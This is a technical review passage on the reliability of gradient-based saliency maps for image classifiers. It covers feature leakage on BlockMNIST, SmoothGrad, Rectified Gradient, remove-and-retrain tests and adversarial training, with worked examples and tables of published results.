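Shah and colleagues built a dataset, BlockMNIST, so that they would know where the label information was. Each image consists of two blocks of 28 by 28 pixels, one above the other in random order. The signal block is a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The null block contains a square with two diagonals, the same in both classes.

A ResNet-18 and a fully connected network both classified 99.99% of test images correctly. The researchers also ran a check missing from the corner patch experiment by setting the whole null block to zero. Almost no predictions changed, so the networks didn't need the null block to reach their decisions. Yet their saliency maps highlighted the null block as well as the digit. After adversarial training, the maps highlighted only the digit.

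Shah and colleagues proposed that this happens because the digit is in the other block in half of the images. A network must recognise a 0 in either place, so drawing part of a 0 over the null block would change its logits. They call it feature leakage when the gradient for one image also highlights places where informative features appear in other images.

Shah and colleagues tested the explanation with a second dataset, BlockMNIST-Top, in which the digit is always in the upper block. The saliency maps of networks trained on it highlighted the digit and left the null block dark. These networks had learned to detect digits only in the upper block, and their accuracy fell from 100% to about 55% when the digit was in the lower block. The same contrast appeared with other pairs of digits and with all ten digits as classes.

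BlockMNIST-Top closely resembles the corner patch experiment with a shared patch, since the same pattern is in the same place in every image. Kim and colleagues found gradient in their patch, while the null block here was dark. Both results can be true, because a region with small gradients can look dark beside a bright digit. The weights from constant inputs move only about as far as the biases do, and the weights from the digit may move much further. Shah and colleagues' usual training procedure also shrinks all weights slightly at every step, which the derivation for a constant pixel leaves out.

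They also ruled out the explanation that the maps contain traces of the random starting weights. On their four benchmark datasets, gradients after training were at least ten times as large as those before training and uncorrelated with them. This is compatible with Woerl and colleagues' finding that maps differ from one training run to the next, because the starting weights can influence which features a network learns even if no trace of the initial gradient survives.

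Five other attribution methods also highlighted the null block in normally trained networks. One was SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image. This averaging would remove rapid local fluctuations, but it didn't remove the leaked gradient. Another was occlusion with squares five or ten pixels wide, so covering part of the null block evidently changed the logit, although erasing the whole block hardly ever changed the class.

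The null block is uninformative about the class of its own image, but pixels in that half of the picture reveal the class in other images. The gradient therefore correctly indicates that a digit there would matter. Shah and colleagues accept that this seems natural in hindsight, but they point out that people use attribution maps to find out which parts of the current image mattered, and the map is misleading for that purpose.

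If the same leakage happens with photographs, some of the gradient on the grass may mark places where other photographs have a gazelle. That would explain why the background is bright but not why the brightness is speckled, since the leaked gradients in BlockMNIST look like digits.

### A version small enough to solve

Shah and colleagues also proved that leakage can occur in a simplified version of the dataset. In its smallest form, each input has ten numbers. One of the first five is 1 or −1, and the other nine are 0. The sign of the nonzero number is the class.

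The proof concerns an infinitely wide ReLU network with one hidden layer. Earlier theoretical work showed that if gradient descent on such a network converges, it finds a classifier that makes the lowest score for the correct class, across all possible inputs, as high as weights of a fixed total size allow. One such classifier, up to a constant factor, is

$$f(x) = \max(0,\ 1 + T) - \max(0,\ 1 - T), \qquad T = x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + x_5.$$

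If the third number is 1, then $T = 1$ and $f = 2$, which is correctly positive. Taking the slope of ReLU at zero as 0, the gradient is

$$(1,\ 1,\ 1,\ 1,\ 1,\ 0,\ 0,\ 0,\ 0,\ 0).$$

The classifier does not use the last five numbers, which never contain a signal. But the saliency map highlights all of the first five equally, although only the third determines the class of this input. Setting the third number to zero reduces $f$ to 0, which leaves the class undecided. The other four highlighted numbers are already zero, so setting them to zero changes nothing.

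The general theorem allows a small amount of noise and longer blocks in place of single numbers. It guarantees that a classifier with this gradient is among the best ones, but not that training will always find it. Real networks with 10,000 hidden units behaved as predicted. After adversarial training, the same architecture highlighted only the number that determined the class, since an attacker can exploit sensitivity to the other four. Shah and colleagues conjecture which classifier adversarial training finds, but do not prove it.

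In this small example, multiplying the gradient by the input would remove the leakage, because the four idle numbers are zero. BlockMNIST is harder because the null block contains bright lines. Integrated gradients multiplies each pixel's value by its average gradient along a path from a reference image, usually black, to the real image. It was among the methods that leaked on BlockMNIST.

### Does the network rely on the null block?

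Later researchers adopted BlockMNIST and disagreed about what leakage reveals. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) added the letter "A" to handwritten digits as a distractor, then put noise on either the digit or the letter. An ordinary ResNet-18 withstood noise on the letter better than noise on the digit, and the gap was much wider for an adversarially trained one. So the ordinary network seems to depend less on the letter than on the digit, which agrees with what Shah and colleagues found when they erased the null block.

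Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating Model Reliance on Non-Robust Features by Smoothing Input Marginal Density*, reproduced the leakage with integrated gradients and gave it a number. If $x_N$ is the null block, their score is the average over images of

$$\left\lVert\, x_N \times \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(\alpha x_N)}{\partial x_N}\, d\alpha \,\right\rVert_2,$$

which is the length of the vector of attributions in that block. The table gives some of their results.

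| Training | Leakage | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 3.657 | 99.12% |
| adversarial, one-step attacks | 3.324 | 99.02% |
| adversarial, multi-step attacks | 2.313 | 98.97% |
| penalty on the input gradient | 3.461 | 94.56% |
| penalty on curvature | 4.258 | 98.48% |
| their own penalty | 2.259 | 93.05% |

Adversarial training with multi-step attacks reduced leakage by 37%, a substantial drop but well short of the complete suppression that Shah and colleagues' pictures suggest. Penalising the input gradient raised accuracy under one kind of attack from zero to 21.14% but hardly changed the leakage. Yang and colleagues conclude from this that robustness to attacks isn't enough to prevent leakage. They also conclude that curvature isn't the cause, since penalising it made leakage worse and replacing ReLU with the smoother softplus function barely helped. Their own method, which penalises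 the gradient of the network's implicit model of images, lowered accuracy by six points.

The score can be high even if the network doesn't rely on the null block. When only the null block is faded to black, the sum of the attributions there equals the resulting change in the logit, but the score uses their Euclidean norm instead. If two pixels have attributions of 2 and −2, the logit doesn't change, but the norm is $\sqrt{8} \approx 2.83$. Doubling every logit also doubles the score without changing any decisions.

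Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, nevertheless describe leakage as the network using irrelevant artefacts to make its predictions. They altered the weights of selected layers so that an image with the artefact produces the same activations as a cleaned copy. With a single cleaned image, leakage fell from 3.597 to 2.417, and accuracy went from 99.17% to 99.03%. The edit changed the gradients, but accuracy was already so high that we can't tell from it whether the network had needed the null block. Shah and colleagues' check suggests that it had not, but they counted changes of class, and a network this confident could lose part of its margin without changing its answer. Recording the margin with and without the null block would show whether this happens.

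The planted regions and DiffROAR test whether a region carries information about the label, and they show that a bright area of a saliency map may carry none. Only the experiments that erase or disturb a region test whether the network relies on it. None of this evidence casts doubt on the gradient as a measure of local sensitivity. It is uncertain how far the results for planted regions carry over to photographs, because the experimenters made the patch and the null block independent of the class, while real backgrounds are often correlated with it.

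## Whether removing the noise gives a truer account of the decision

Removing noise from a saliency map should show more accurately what the network uses if the noise is spurious, but should lose information if the noise is informative. Researchers have produced cleaner maps by changing how they compute the maps and by training networks differently. The first approach is easier to test because it leaves the network unchanged, so one can check the cleaned map against the same decisions, whereas the second produces a different network.

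### Averaging over noisy copies

SmoothGrad averages the saliency maps of many noisy copies of an image. With $n$ copies, the map is

$$\hat M_c(x) = \frac{M_c(x + \epsilon_1) + \dots + M_c(x + \epsilon_n)}{n},$$

where each $\epsilon_k$ is a fresh draw of Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$.

Smilkov and colleagues got the best-looking maps with $\sigma$ at 10 to 20% of the range of pixel values, and saw little change beyond 50 copies. If part of a pixel's gradient varies independently from copy to copy, averaging 50 copies shrinks that part to about $1/\sqrt{50}$, or 14%, of its size and leaves the part common to all the copies unchanged.

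What the average computes is disputed. Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks*, show that as the number of copies grows, it converges to the exact gradient of a smoothed score:

$$\hat M_c(x) \to \nabla \bar S_c(x), \qquad \bar S_c(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[S_c(x + \epsilon)\big].$$

The slope of the zigzag score from the third section alternates between 6 and −4. The noise that SmoothGrad adds is far wider than each zigzag, so the smoothed score rises by about 1 per unit of brightness, and SmoothGrad gives a value close to 1.

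Seo, Choe and colleagues (2018), in *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative*, had come to the opposite conclusion, that SmoothGrad does not smooth the gradient. They expanded the average as a Taylor series. For a single pixel it begins

$$\mathbb{E}\big[M(x+\epsilon)\big] = M(x) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}M''(x) + \frac{\sigma^4}{8}M''''(x) + \dots$$

The first term is the raw gradient, not scaled down, and the other terms are higher derivatives. Seo and colleagues found no term that corresponds to smoothing.

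But the higher terms can do the smoothing by cancelling part of the first. Suppose the gradient is $M(x) = 1 + 5\cos(kx)$, a steady slope of 1 with a ripple of height 5. The series then adds up to

$$1 + 5\,e^{-k^2\sigma^2/2}\cos(kx).$$

With $k\sigma = 3$, the ripple shrinks from 5 to about 0.06 while the steady slope stays at 1, so the two accounts agree where both apply.

The series also requires the score to have many derivatives, and a ReLU network's score doesn't. Its gradient is constant between gate switches, so all the higher terms are zero and, according to the series, SmoothGrad changes nothing. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that networks are only piecewise differentiable, but point out that they can closely approximate smooth functions. That doesn't help much, because two functions can have nearly equal values and very different slopes, as the zigzag shows.

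Zhou and colleagues' account is better, but it doesn't settle whether the smoothed network is a good guide to the decision about the original photograph. For a CIFAR-10 image, noise at 10% of the pixel range has a typical length of $0.1 \times \sqrt{3072} \approx 5.5$, eleven times the length of the perturbations with which Ilyas and colleagues reduced a network's accuracy to zero. Random noise reduces accuracy much less than an attack of the same length, but SmoothGrad still averages gradients over images far outside the region where the original gradient approximates the network well.

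Zhou and colleagues also scored the maps, and SmoothGrad highlighted labelled objects better than the raw gradient did (0.704 against 0.641). The raw gradient did better on sparseness (0.559 against 0.520) and on a measure of whether a map reflects what the network has learned (0.028 against 0.032, where lower is better). The score for highlighting objects can't settle the dispute, since using it means assuming that a good map highlights the object.

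### Blocking weak contributions at every layer

Rectified Gradient, the method that Kim and colleagues designed to follow from their hypothesis about irrelevant activations, changes the ReLU gate in the backward pass. The ordinary gate lets gradient through every active unit. Theirs lets it through only if the unit's activation times its gradient exceeds a threshold $\tau$:

$$R_i^{(l)} = \mathbb{1}\big[a_i^{(l)} R_i^{(l+1)} > \tau\big] \cdot R_i^{(l+1)}.$$

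They set $\tau$ separately for each layer, at a chosen percentile $q$ of that layer's products, so that some gradient always survives. Finally, they multiply the result by the pixel values and, in the basic version, set negative values to zero.

They illustrate the choice of the product with the four-input function from the first section, $f = a_1 + 10a_2 - 100a_3 + 1000a_4$ plus a constant, at the point $(3, 2, 1, 0)$. With $q = 74$, only one of the four inputs passes.

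| Input | Activation | Gradient | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| $a_2$ | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| $a_3$ | 1 | −100 | −100 |
| $a_4$ | 0 | 1000 | 0 |

Selecting by activation would keep $a_1$, selecting by gradient would keep $a_4$, and selecting by the absolute value of their product would keep $a_3$, which dominates the output. Kim and colleagues reject all three. A classifier picks the class with the largest logit, so they count only contributions that raise that logit, and their rule keeps $a_2$.

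This choice discards the input that $f$ depends on most. Setting $a_3$ to zero would raise $f$ by 100, while setting $a_2$ to zero would lower it by only 20. Rectified Gradient is therefore suited to showing evidence for a class, but it can hide the strongest influence on the score when that influence is negative.

The threshold also determines how much background remains. For photographs of a cabbage butterfly, the maps changed little between $q = 20$ and $q = 80$. Between 80 and 90 they highlighted the butterfly along with flowers or grass, which Kim and colleagues thought might help the network identify it. Above 95 they highlighted mainly the spots on the wing. Their comparisons with other methods used $q = 98$. The network was the same at every threshold, so the clean background at that setting isn't evidence that the network ignores the grass.

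The table compares saliency maps for the four-pixel network from the first section with what the network relies on. SmoothGrad uses $\sigma = 0.2$ and infinitely many copies, and Rectified Gradient lets only the strongest hidden unit through. The last column shows how far the margin falls when the pixel is set to zero.

| Pixel | Raw gradient | SmoothGrad | Gradient × input | Rectified Gradient | Fall in margin |
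|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (dog) | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| 2 (dog) | 3 | 2.4 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 3 (grass) | 6 | 5.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 4 (grass) | −1 | −0.6 | −0.4 | 0 | −0.4 |

SmoothGrad leaves the brightest pixel on the grass, because the unit behind it stays on in most noisy copies. Rectified Gradient moves the brightest pixel to the dog and gives pixels 2 and 3 nearly the right values. But multiplying the gradient by the input has the same effect on the ranking, and it also keeps the evidence against "dog" in pixel 4. Every method understates pixel 1, although the decision depends on it most. The hidden unit for pixel 1 is off, so Rectified Gradient can't select it, and SmoothGrad's noise turns it on in only about 2% of the copies.

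### Removing pixels and retraining

Kim and colleagues tested real maps with remove-and-retrain, the method that DiffROAR extends. They replaced the highest-ranked pixels with a constant and trained a new network on the altered images. If the map ranks useful pixels first, the new network's accuracy should fall quickly as more pixels are replaced. They also used keep-and-retrain, which replaces the lowest-ranked pixels instead, so accuracy should stay high.

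They replaced 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90% of the pixels in CIFAR-10 images and trained three networks for each fraction and method. They reported the area under the accuracy curve for removal and the area over it for keeping, so lower is better in both columns.

| Ranking | Remove | Keep |
|---|---|---|
| random | 0.5562 | 0.4438 |
| raw gradient | 0.5568 | 0.4455 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.5536 | 0.4444 |
| guided backpropagation | 0.5504 | 0.4270 |
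| DeepLIFT | 0.5519 | 0.3928 |
| integrated gradients | 0.5428 | 0.4185 |
| gradient × input | 0.5408 | 0.4176 |
| Rectified Gradient | 0.5385 | 0.3382 |

(Guided backpropagation blocks negative gradients at every ReLU as well as gradients through inactive units.)

With a random ranking, removing the top pixels is the same as removing the bottom ones, so the two numbers in the first row add up to 1. An area can therefore be read roughly as an average accuracy. New networks averaged about 56% when Kim and colleagues removed pixels at random, and about 66% ($1 - 0.3382$) when they kept the pixels that Rectified Gradient ranked highest.

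The ten-point gain is probably real, even with only three networks per setting and no error bars. The removal results are much closer together. Rectified Gradient beats the random ranking by less than two points and gradient × input by only 0.2, a difference that could easily be chance. Much of Rectified Gradient's advantage in the removal test may come from multiplying by the pixel values, as in the four-pixel network.

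The raw gradient did no better than chance in either test. If the scattered pixels were especially useful for classification, removing them should have hurt a new network's accuracy, or keeping them should have helped it. SmoothGrad did no better, so in these tests averaging made the maps look much cleaner without finding more useful pixels.

The noise could be accurate despite the removal result. Suppose pixels 1 and 2 always have the same value, as do pixels 3 and 4, and a network computes $x_1 + x_3$. Its saliency map is $(1, 0, 1, 0)$, which is correct. Removing the two highlighted pixels loses no information, because a new network can use their copies. Two pixels removed at random would sometimes be a matching pair, so the correct map scores worse than chance. Neighbouring pixels in photographs are often this similar, and removing the pixels highlighted by a scattered map usually leaves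 some of each similar group in the image.

In this example, however, keeping the bright pixels preserves everything the network needs, so the correct map should do well in the second test. The raw gradient did not do well, and similarity between neighbouring pixels can't explain why.

Kim and colleagues' treatment of the maps might explain the scores. As in the corner patch experiment, they thresholded the other methods' maps. In their visual comparisons, they kept only the top 5% of values and set the rest to zero. If they used the same cut-off here, the other 95% of pixels would have tied for last place, and the software would have ordered them arbitrarily. All the fractions they tested were larger than 5%, so most of the ranking would have been arbitrary, and the scores would have been close to chance for almost any map.

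Given the DiffROAR results, this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, and the experiments suggest that the raw gradient is a poor guide to label information in ordinary networks. Because the experiments, including DiffROAR, retrain the network, they do not show whether the original network needs the specks.

The keep test also favours maps that concentrate on the object, because they preserve connected pieces of it and the border between kept and missing pixels can reveal its shape. Someone who outlined each object by hand would probably do well in the test without knowing anything about the network. Rectified Gradient's score shows that its maps contain useful pixels, but those pixels may be useful because they lie on the object, not because this network relied on them.

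### Whether cleaned maps ignore the later layers

A map explains a decision only if it depends on the computation that produced the decision. The last layers of a classifier turn features into a choice between classes, such as dog and cat, so a map that would stay the same if those layers had random weights can't explain the choice.

Many modified backward rules have this defect. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (Zheng, Sang and Xu, 2025) discusses an argument by Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) about the $z^+$ rule, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation that passes values back only through positive contributions. Under this rule, each step back multiplies the values by a matrix with no negative entries. As more of these matrices are multiplied together, their product comes closer to sending every starting vector in the same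 direction.

Suppose each of five layers multiplies by

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The result is about $(3.81,\ 3.78)$ when starting from "dog", $(1, 0)$, and $(3.78,\ 3.81)$ when starting from "cat", $(0, 1)$. The two maps are almost identical, so neither explains the choice of one class over the other.

According to Zheng and colleagues, the argument doesn't cover guided backpropagation or Rectified Gradient, which also pass values back through negative weights. They give a broader explanation that does. Consider one layer without added constants, with weight vectors $w_i$ and input $x$. Let $r_i$ be the gradient arriving at unit $i$. The map is the sum of $r_i w_i$ over the active units, and its inner product with the input is

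$$\langle R, x \rangle = \sum_i r_i \langle w_i, x \rangle = \sum_i r_i a_i.$$

The terms on the right are the products that Rectified Gradient uses to select units. Kim and colleagues interpret each product as a unit's contribution to the output, but the product also measures how much the unit makes the map resemble the layer's input. Keeping only the units with the largest products therefore tends to make the map look more like the image, whatever the later layers do.

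For example, let $x = (1, 0)$, $w_1 = (1, 1)$ and $w_2 = (1, -1)$. Both units are active. If the gradients arriving at them are 1 and −1, the ordinary map is $w_1 - w_2 = (0, 2)$, which is perpendicular to the input. Blocking the negative gradient leaves $(1, 1)$, whose cosine similarity with the input is 0.71. With many units whose weights point in all directions, the components perpendicular to the input cancel. Zheng and colleagues prove that the map then approaches a scaled copy of the input, even though the weights are random.

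In VGG-16 with untrained weights, guided backpropagation, Rectified Gradient and two forms of relevance propagation all produced maps that resembled the input photograph. A clean map with recognisable shapes can therefore come from a network that has learned nothing.

Zheng and colleagues nevertheless defend these methods, arguing that the maps show what input information the network uses and that people are wrong to read them as importance scores. In the trained VGG-16, the maps kept the outline of a bird and lost the leaves and branches, which Zheng and colleagues attribute to background information failing to activate the later layers. Kim and colleagues found plenty of background activation in every convolutional layer, but in a far smaller network. The maps also changed considerably when Zheng and colleagues removed most of the weights in the top layers, so they are sensitive to at least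 some changes there.

In another experiment, guided backpropagation maps were fed back into a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. For some images, the map produced much the same evidence for the decision as the photograph had, and the network made fewer errors on these images than on the rest. At least for guided backpropagation, then, the maps contain information about how the network will behave.

This defence concedes the main point in the dispute about noise. Randomising the later layers changes the decision but leaves the maps nearly the same, so the maps can't show which of the available features determined the decision. Such a rule may remove a speck because it doesn't look like the photograph, whether or not it affected the decision.

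Kim and colleagues anticipated some of this criticism. They prove that Rectified Gradient with $\tau = 0$ equals guided backpropagation multiplied by the input, and they cite a proof that guided backpropagation partially reconstructs the image. They reply that this proof assumes normally distributed quantities, and the products in their method aren't normally distributed. But a method can still behave as a proof describes when it doesn't meet the proof's assumptions, and Zheng and colleagues later reached a similar result under weaker assumptions.

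They also reply with an experiment. They perturbed images slightly so that the network changed its answer, and the Rectified Gradient maps often changed a great deal. When those maps didn't, the other methods' maps hardly changed either. But the perturbation also alters activations in the early layers, which would change any map that depends on them. Comparing the maps for two classes on the same photograph would better isolate the contribution of the later layers.

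### Training networks to have cleaner maps

The other approach leaves the gradient alone and changes the network. Smilkov and colleagues found that adding noise to images during training sharpened the maps, and that combining this with SmoothGrad gave the clearest ones. Adversarial training has attracted more study. At each step, an attacker changes the training image $x$ so as to raise the loss $L$ as much as possible, and the network with weights $\theta$ then learns from the altered image with its correct label $y$:

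$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{|\delta_i| \le \varepsilon} L(x + \delta, y;\theta)\Big].$$

Here the attacker may change each pixel value by at most $\varepsilon$.

Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, credit Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019), among others, with the early observation that such networks have saliency maps which match features people recognise. They also cite Etmann and colleagues (2019) for a theoretical justification in linear classifiers. A few lines of algebra show why one might expect a connection there. If the score is $w^\top x$ and the class depends on its sign, the shortest perturbation that changes the class has length

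$$\frac{|w^\top x|}{\lVert w \rVert} = \lVert x \rVert \, |\cos(w, x)|.$$

The classifier's saliency map is its weights. For an image of a given length, the classifier is hardest to fool when these weights point in the same direction as the image or in the opposite one, so robustness makes the map look like the image.

Lunk and colleagues ask a different question, namely why the maps are sparse, with most values close to zero. The attack calculation in the second section gives a clue. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss and $\varepsilon$ is small, the worst perturbation raises the loss by about

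$$\varepsilon \sum_i |g_i| = \varepsilon \lVert g \rVert_1.$$

Adversarial training therefore acts like a penalty on the sum of absolute gradients, the $\ell_1$ norm. Such penalties tend to push some values to exactly zero.

Suppose one pixel records a signal as $x_1 = s$ and another records it as $x_2 = 0.8s$. A linear classifier recovers $s$ if its weights satisfy $w_1 + 0.8w_2 = 1$. Minimising $|w_1| + |w_2|$ gives $(1, 0)$, so the second pixel doesn't appear in the saliency map. Minimising the sum of squares, as weight decay does, gives about $(0.61,\ 0.49)$, so both pixels are bright in the map. The first classifier ignores the second pixel even though that pixel is equally informative in both cases.

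Their theorem makes the connection rigorous for ReLU networks with one hidden layer and two classes. The training objective has three parts: the ordinary loss, a term weighted by $\varepsilon$ that measures how far an attacker can push the score in the wrong direction, and weight decay. The theorem lets the number of images and hidden units grow while $\varepsilon$ and the weight decay shrink at matching rates. Some subsequence of the best networks then converges to a classifier with the lowest possible expected loss. Among all such classifiers, it minimises

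$$\int \lVert \nabla f(x) \rVert_1 \, d\mu(x) + \alpha\,[f]_{\mathcal{B}},$$

where $\mu$ is the distribution of images, $[f]_{\mathcal{B}}$ measures how large the weights of a network computing $f$ must be, and $\alpha$ is the limiting ratio of weight decay to $\varepsilon$.

Lunk and colleagues state that this result applies to a variant of adversarial training that matches the usual form only for particular loss functions, and that it doesn't cover deep networks. A sparse map can also still be untidy. An $\ell_1$ penalty doesn't depend on where pixels lie, so a few isolated specks on the grass would satisfy it as well as a few pixels on the dog's ear. The theorem explains why most of the map goes dark but not why the remaining bright pixels should be on the object.

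Training against larger attacks gave sparser gradients with smaller $\ell_1$ norms, both for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. One measure of sparsity, the share of values below a fixed threshold, could rise merely because all gradients shrink, but a second measure that doesn't depend on their overall size showed the same trend. Training against attacks limited by the length of the whole perturbation did not increase sparsity on the second measure. A map's sparsity therefore depends partly on the attacks used in training, not only on which pixels contain evidence.

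### Cleaner maps, accuracy and trust

*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* compares three versions of each network: ordinary training, adversarial training, and adversarial training plus a block that blurs an early layer's feature maps. The blurring suppresses differences between neighbouring activations, so it acts directly on a suspected source of speckle. The paper measures faithfulness by removing the pixels ranked highest in a map and recording how much the network's performance falls. The table shows some of the results for the plain gradient; higher values mean sparser or more faithful maps.

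| Dataset | Measure | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial with blurring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion MNIST | accuracy | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| | sparsity | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| | faithfulness | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10 | accuracy | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| | sparsity | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| | faithfulness | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Imagenette | accuracy | 96.3% | 70.8% | 66.6% |
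| | sparsity | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| | faithfulness | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.19 |

On Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10, adversarial training made the maps much sparser but hardly more faithful. If noise were the main reason raw gradients identify important pixels badly, we would expect a larger gain. Replacing raw gradients with integrated gradients helped far more. For the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, it raised faithfulness from 0.20 to 0.42 without changing the network. Integrated gradients take account of what happens between a reference image and the photograph, so this suggests that the bigger problem with raw gradients is that they reflect only small changes to the image, not that they are noisy.

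Comparing these scores between networks requires some caution, because one network may be more sensitive than another to losing any pixels. Scores for random rankings on each network would have shown how much of the difference came from the maps. Blurring raised the score on Imagenette from 0.13 to 0.19, but the accuracy of the network with blurring was also 30 points lower than the ordinary network's.

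The researchers also found that adversarial training made the maps more stable when they added noise to the image, but less stable relative to the network's output, so a map could change even though the logits barely moved. Blurring reduced this effect, but the ordinary networks, which had the noisiest maps, still had the best scores for stability relative to output on all three datasets.

People still preferred the cleaner maps. The researchers asked 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision to rate maps of Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10 images on a five-point scale. The average rating for the statement that they trusted the model's classification on the basis of the explanation was 2.02 for ordinary networks, 3.08 for adversarially trained ones and 3.14 with blurring. Yet the ordinary networks were about ten points more accurate on both datasets. The students' trust evidently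 depended on how the maps looked, so such ratings are not evidence that removing noise makes a map represent the network's decision more accurately.

### What a second network can reveal about the first

A clean map from an adversarially trained network may be accurate for that network without showing that the noise in the ordinary network's map was spurious. The adversarially trained network may have stopped using something that the ordinary one relied on. In the example of two pixels recording the same signal, the classifier with weights $(0.61,\ 0.49)$ does use the second pixel, since setting that pixel to zero lowers its output from $s$ to about $0.61s$. The other classifier's cleaner map doesn't show this dependence.

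Earlier experiments suggest that adversarial training can clean a saliency map either by removing sensitivity the network hardly needed or by removing features it used. On BlockMNIST, adversarial training darkened the null block, but Shah and colleagues had found that erasing this block changed almost none of the ordinary network's answers, so the training removed sensitivity that the network hardly needed for its decisions. With photographs, however, Ilyas and colleagues showed that ordinary networks can classify using non-robust features, which adversarial training discourages. The loss of accuracy in the table would be expected if the networks had given up some useful features, though the difficulty of adversarial training may also contribute. In the distracting-letter experiment in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, adversarial training made the network depend more clearly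 on the digit, which also fits a real change in what networks use.

Lunk and colleagues' networks with the weakest adversarial training are the most useful for separating these explanations. They were about as accurate as ordinary networks but had sparser gradients, so a classifier can apparently do without much of the noise while losing little accuracy. An ordinary network might still depend on it, just as one of two equally good classifiers may use a pixel that the other ignores. An experimenter could test this by altering the pixels that are bright only in the ordinary network's map and checking whether that network changes its answers more often than when the same number of other pixels from the same region are altered.
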